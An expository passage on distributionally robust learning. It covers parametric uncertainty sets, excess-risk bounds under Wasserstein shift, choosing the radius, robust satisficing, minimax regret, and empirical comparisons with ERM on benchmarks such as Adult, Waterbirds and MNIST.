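In *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022), Iyengar, Lam and Wang change the centre of the ball instead of the distance. They fit a parametric model, such as a normal distribution, and draw the ball around it. The radius has to cover both the misspecification error, which is the distance from P to the best model in the family, and the error in estimating the parameters. For the Wasserstein distance and a normal model with known covariance,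 the estimation error is the error in the sample mean, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). The excess risk is again at most 2ρV*.

When P is the uniform distribution on a cube, as in the earlier example of Wasserstein coverage, the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is at most 0.21√d from P, or 2.1 when d = 100. With 10,000 examples, the error in the mean adds 0.11, so a ball of radius about 2.25 around the fitted normal distribution covers P. A ball around the empirical distribution needs a radius of at least 7.8, and that radius cannot fall to 2.25 until n passes about 10^58. In two dimensions, the empirical distribution is the better centre for large samples, because the normal distribution's misspecification error is about 0.3 and the empirical distribution soon comes closer to P than that.

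The misspecification error remains even with unlimited data, and in 100 dimensions it keeps the bound above 4.2 times the slope of the best loss. The learner also has to choose a radius without knowing this error. The obvious estimate of the error is the distance from the sample to the fitted model, but it can be wrong by as much as the distance from P_n to P, the large quantity the method was meant to avoid.

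A learner could also minimise the risk under the fitted model, without a ball around it. Iyengar and colleagues show that the bound for this method contains the steepest slope of any loss in the class instead of the slope of the best one, so errors in the model can do more harm. This comparison is also between upper bounds.

Dimension and class complexity still affect how much computation is needed. The worst case around a continuous model involves an integral, which Iyengar and colleagues approximate with m simulated examples. For the sampled Wasserstein ball to still contain P, m must be of order (2/ρ)^d, which is about 10^13 for ρ = 0.1 and d = 10. A second theorem removes the exponential dependence on d, but m then grows in proportion to the complexity of the class and to 1/ρ⁶. Simulated examples are usually much easier to obtain than real ones, so the method is attractive when data are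 scarce and the model fits well. Iyengar and colleagues advise against it when the family fits poorly or when H is no more complex than the family, and suggest using cross-validation to decide.

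## Excess loss on the distribution met in use, and the choice of radius

A learner who will use the predictor under a shifted distribution Q wants a small target excess risk, meaning that the predictor's risk under Q is close to that of h_Q, the best predictor in H for Q. Minimising the worst-case risk does not guarantee this, as the two-predictor example showed.

### What a larger radius gains and loses

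Let s be the Wasserstein distance of order 1 from P to Q. Suppose that the loss of every predictor in H changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the loss of h_Q by at most L_Q. Write E for the robust excess risk of ĥ. If the radius ρ is at least s, then

R(Q, ĥ) ≤ R_ρ(P, ĥ), because Q is in the ball,

R_ρ(P, ĥ) ≤ R_ρ(P, h_Q) + E, by the definition of E,

R_ρ(P, h_Q) ≤ R(Q, h_Q) + L_Q(ρ + s), because every distribution in the ball is within ρ + s of Q.

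The target excess risk is therefore at most L_Q(ρ + s) + E. If ρ is smaller than s, the nearest distribution in the ball is s − ρ away from Q, which adds L(s − ρ) to the first line. For L = 10, L_Q = 1 and a shift of s = 0.1, the bound without E is as follows.

| Radius | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

At radius 0 this is the bound for ERM. The bound is smallest when the radius equals the shift, and at ten times that radius it is no better than ERM's. The bound can improve on ERM's only if h_Q has a flatter loss than the steepest predictor in the class. If L_Q equals L, the bound is 2Ls for every radius up to s and increases for larger radii.

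### Estimating the radius from unlabelled data

Lee and Raginsky give a procedure for a learner who has n labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q. They assume that an unknown map T moves each input x to T(x), and that the label has the same distribution given T(x) after the shift as it had given x before, as would happen if a sensor were recalibrated. If T is invertible and is the optimal transport map from the old input distribution to the new one, the distance between P and Q equals the distance between their input distributions, so the learner needs no labels from Q. For order 1 and inputs in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the procedure has three steps.

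1. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the n old inputs and the m new ones, which is a linear program.
2. Add a correction for the sampling error of each sample, of order n^(−1/d) and m^(−1/d), to get the radius ρ̂.
3. Train on the labelled examples with a ball of radius ρ̂.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the target excess risk is then at most

2Lρ̂ + 48𝒞/√n + 48LD/√n + 3M√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

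As before, 𝒞 is the entropy integral, D the diameter of the data space and M the largest loss. This bound omits the learned predictor's risk under P and the term for the disagreement between the best predictors for P and Q, both of which appear in older bounds for learning across domains.

The bound still depends on dimension through ρ̂. For uniform data on the ten-dimensional cube with unit variance in each coordinate, n = m = 10,000 and no shift, the distance between the two samples averages at least 1.1, and each correction must be at least 1.1 to cover its own sampling error. The radius is therefore at least about 3.3, and the first term of the bound is at least 6.6L. By comparison, two independent points drawn from the cube are typically only 4.4 apart. For orders p above 1, the paper gives the corrections an exponent of p/d, but the volume argument for Wasserstein coverage rules out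 any rate faster than n^(−1/d).

The learner also cannot check the assumption about labels without labels from Q. If a hospital changes its diagnostic criteria while its patients stay the same, the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not.

### Separating the uncovered shift from the cost of caution

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* avoids the dimension-dependent rate by taking the shift as given, whatever it is, and bounding the sampling error of expected losses instead of the distance from P to P_n. For balls of order 1 and bounded, L-Lipschitz losses on a bounded space, it proves that the target excess risk of ĥ is at most the sum of four terms:

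- L times the distance from Q to the ball around P, which is s − ρ, or 0 once the ball contains Q;
- the largest rise within the ball in the risk of h_P, the best predictor for P;
- the lowest risk under P minus the lowest risk under Q;
- a statistical error of (48𝒞 + 72LD)/√n + 2M√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

The first term falls as the radius grows and the second rises. The third does not depend on the learner or vanish with more data. For ERM, the paper's bound has Ls in place of the first two terms.

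The predictor h_P satisfies the same bound at every radius, without the statistical error. Its risk under Q exceeds its risk under some distribution in the ball by at most L times the uncovered distance, and its risk in the ball exceeds its risk under P by at most the second term. When the best predictor for P is unique and clearly better than the rest, ERM converges to h_P, so with enough data the theorem gives no reason to prefer the robust learner. Any advantage it has is in smaller samples, or in problems where several predictors do almost equally well under P and some of them have much steeper losses. The constants are also large. With L = D = 1, the term 72LD/√n alone falls to 0.1 only at about 518,000 examples.

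### Robust satisficing

Choosing a radius means guessing a distance between distributions, which few practitioners can do with confidence. Long, Sim and Zhou proposed an alternative in 2023 called robust satisficing, in which the learner chooses an acceptable loss τ instead. The method then finds the predictor h with the smallest k such that

R(Q, h) ≤ τ + k·W_1(Q, P_n) for every distribution Q.

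The satisficing learner lets the risk under any distribution Q, not only those in an uncertainty set, exceed a target τ by at most k times Q's distance from the sample. The smallest such k is called the fragility, and it never exceeds L. The target τ is usually the lowest average loss on the sample plus a tolerance ε. In terms of the Wasserstein dual, the worst-case learner fixes the radius and minimises the loss, while the satisficing learner fixes τ and minimises the multiplier λ at which the average inflated loss is at most τ.

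Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, gave the method its first statistical guarantees. They set the tolerance as a fraction ε of the lowest average loss. Under a shift of size s, their bound on target excess risk is ε times the lowest risk under Q, plus (2 + ε)L(s + r_n), where r_n is the coverage radius, of order n^(−1/d) in high dimensions. Every term grows with ε, so the bound is smallest at ε = 0, which is ERM. The 2026 paper replaces it with

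k·s + ε + (lowest risk under P − lowest risk under Q) + a statistical error of order 1/√n,

where ε is now an absolute amount. Raising ε lowers the fragility k, so this bound does have a trade-off.

An example in the 2026 paper shows how worst-case learning and robust satisficing can differ. The loss is |1 − xz|, the learner chooses x between 0 and 1, and every training value of z is 1, so there is no sampling error. ERM gives x = 1, as does worst-case learning at every radius below 1. Robust satisficing gives x = 1 − ε, and this smaller x helps only if z grows. With ε = 0.3, if z moves to 2, the loss is 0.4 for robust satisficing and 1 for the other two methods. If z moves to 0.5, the loss is 0.65 for robust satisficing and 0.5, the lowest possible, for the others.

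In many problems, worst-case learning and satisficing can produce the same predictors. For linear regression with absolute loss, when only the inputs can shift, the worst-case learner minimises the average loss plus ρ times the length of the weight vector. The satisficing learner finds the shortest weight vector whose average loss is at most τ. Every τ therefore corresponds to some ρ, and the methods differ only in how easy the parameter is to set. Li and colleagues compared them on simulated data in which the true weights shrink by 10% after training. The best errors were similar. When each parameter was within 15% of its best value, the worst-case learner's error rose as high as 0.30, while the satisficing learner's rose only to 0.125. The shift in this test suits both methods, since both shrink the weights.

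### Setting the parameters from partial knowledge

The training data do not determine the right radius without some information about the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives rules for choosing the radius from two kinds of partial information about the shift.

If the learner knows the size s of the shift but not its direction, the paper recommends a radius of ρ = s. For robust satisficing, it sets τ to the worst-case loss of the ERM predictor over the ball of radius s. This ball contains Q, so the first term of the worst-case learner's bound is 0, while the satisficing bound still has the extra term k·s. The second terms of the two bounds are equal up to sampling error, so the worst-case bound is smaller.

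If the learner knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, it can construct the shifted distribution P_t that the guess implies. The radius is the distance from P to P_t, and τ is the loss of the ERM predictor under P_t. Apart from sampling error, robust satisficing has the smaller bound if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance. If the guess is right or too high, the ball covers Q, but the learner also guards against every other shift of that size, and neither bound is always smaller.

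The paper tested both rules on a newsvendor who stocks two products. Demand for each averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2. Each unit short costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and each leftover unit costs 1. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of order 1 would give the same order as ERM, because the loss has the same steepest slope in demand whatever the newsvendor orders, so the worst case adds the same amount to the loss of every order. The simulation therefore allows only shifts in mean demand.

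Over shifts of known size in 500 random directions, the worst-case learner generally had lower loss than the satisficing learner, which did worse than ERM overall. The worst-case learner stocks more of the second product, which greatly reduces its loss when demand for that product rises and slightly increases it when demand for the first rises. When the direction was known and the true shift was 16, both robust methods beat ERM at low guesses of the shift's size if demand rose mainly for the second product. If it rose mainly for the first, both ended up worse than ERM as the guess grew, and the satisficing learner deteriorated faster.

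### Stocking ten stores

The paper's application is a network of ten stores that order stock before they see demand, at 5, 10 or 20 per unit. Once they see demand, they can ship goods between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. In training, demand at each store averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 7. In use, the vector of mean demands shifts upward by a distance of 4 in a known direction. This shift is small, adding at most about 13 units to a mean total of 200.

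Both robust methods order more stock in advance than ERM and spend less on emergency orders. When the learner underestimates the shift, both usually cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing costs the least if the estimate is far too low. When the learner overestimates the shift, the result depends on the price of initial orders. At a price of 5, the worst-case learner quickly fills the stores. Its emergency costs are already close to zero, so more stock saves almost nothing, and it costs much more than ERM. At a price of 20, it orders more cautiously, while the satisficing learner keeps adding stock in proportion to the estimated shift and costs more than the worst-case learner. Robust satisficing did better at most settings on the 95th percentile of cost, which the theory does not cover.

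### Minimising the worst excess loss

A learner who cares about target excess risk could minimise its largest value over the set, instead of the largest risk. This is minimax regret:

minimise over h: sup over Q in the set of { R(Q, h) − inf over h′ of R(Q, h′) }.

The two objectives differ most when some distributions are noisier than others. Every predictor has a high risk on a very noisy distribution, so that distribution determines the worst case even if the choice of predictor hardly matters there. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs two distributions, one without noise, for which the worst-case learner has an excess risk of 0.21 on one and the regret learner has at most 0.03 on either. Those numbers would arise, for instance, if one predictor had risks of 0 and 0.50 on the clean and noisy distributions and the other had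 0.21 and 0.47. The worst-case learner would then pick the second predictor because its risk on the noisy distribution is 0.03 lower.

Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, determine how much this matters for least-squares regression when Q can be any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of order 2 from P. As the shift s goes to 0, the worst-case learner matches the best method up to a constant factor, and its excess risk is of order s². The Lipschitz argument gives only order s because it does not use the fact that squared error is flat at its minimum. For a shift of fixed size, the worst-case learner still attains the best possible rate if the residuals have a bounded effective rank, meaning that their variation is concentrated in a few directions. Otherwise, it is worse than the best method by factors that grow with the dimension. Minimax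 regret attains the best rate in general, as does least squares with a penalty on the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

### Choosing a radius by validation

Most practitioners tune the radius on held-out data. If those data come from P, the radius with the lowest ordinary validation error protects only against sampling error, not against a change in distribution. Using worst-case 0–1 error over a divergence ball instead does not help, because it ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error.

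Duchi and Namkoong suggest two heuristics for choosing the radius ρ and the parameter k of a divergence ball. The first sorts the training data by response value, cuts them into five equal groups and holds out a fifth of each. The learner trains with several values of ρ and k and keeps the model that does best on its worst held-out group. The second keeps the model with the lowest error on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. In one simulation, the right regression weights depended on a hidden variable between 0 and 1, and low values were rare. A model tuned on 100 extra examples where the variable was 0.5 also did well where it was 0, a value absent from the training data, and lost little average accuracy.

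Neither heuristic adds a guarantee. The formal protection still covers only the ball the learner chooses, and the future distribution may lie outside that ball or differ from the held-out groups. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose the divergence and radius.

In their main test on real images, first reported in 2018, they mixed a few typed digits into 60,000 handwritten ones and trained the last layer of a small neural network with a chi-squared ball of radius 50. The table gives the error rate on typed digits, in percent.

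| Typed share of training data | ERM, all digits | Robust, all digits | ERM, digit 9 | Robust, digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

Error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. Moving all the weight to a group with share p gives a chi-squared divergence of (1/p − 1)/2, which is 49.5 when p is 1%. In the 1% row, a radius of 50 is therefore just large enough for the ball to include a distribution of only typed digits. It is too small in the 0.1% row, and no radius is large enough in the first row, where training included no typed digits. The method helped on average in all of these rows, but in the first row its error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

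In a second test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, top-five accuracy rose from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the overall gain came from regularisation. If so, protection against distribution shift does not explain the whole result.

### Recent tests on natural shifts

Newer comparisons are less favourable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) noted that worst-case training had been ineffective on real shifts in tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular benchmarks, including the Adult income data and a bank marketing dataset. None of the methods below uses group labels. The scores are averages over the five benchmarks, and higher is better.

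| Method | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-squared ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |

All three robust methods lose two to three points on the mean. The chi-squared ball raises the worst score by three points over the neural network, but by fewer than two over ordinary boosted trees. Results vary widely between datasets. The KL ball raised the worst score by 9.6 points on one benchmark and lowered it by more than 9 on two others, and on the bank data all three robust methods had a lower worst score than ERM.

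Standard worst-case training did even worse in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), where the task was to predict income on the Adult data after a shift in education. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% for ERM and 3% for standard worst-case training, which collapsed at every setting tested. Group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss over groups the learner labels in advance, reached 56%. The paper's own method, which also allows for uncertainty about each group's distribution, reached 61%.

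Such results support Hu and colleagues' proposal to limit the uncertainty set to shifts with a known structure. Group DRO does this by allowing only the proportions of the labelled groups to change.

Even with group labels, a large network can memorise the few examples of a minority group, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. The training loss on that group is then close to zero, but the classifier can be as biased on new data as one trained by ERM. A learner that covers changes in the mix of groups can also miss changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. Most methods lost accuracy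 on their worst group, and the accuracy of one, PDE, fell by about 34.7%, although it had slightly beaten the paper's own method on the original test set.

*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that ERM generalises well and withstands moderate shifts when constraints leave few feasible decisions. If one decision's expected loss under P is lower than every other's by more than 2Ls, it remains the best under any distribution within s of P, so a learner with enough data to identify it gains nothing from a larger radius.
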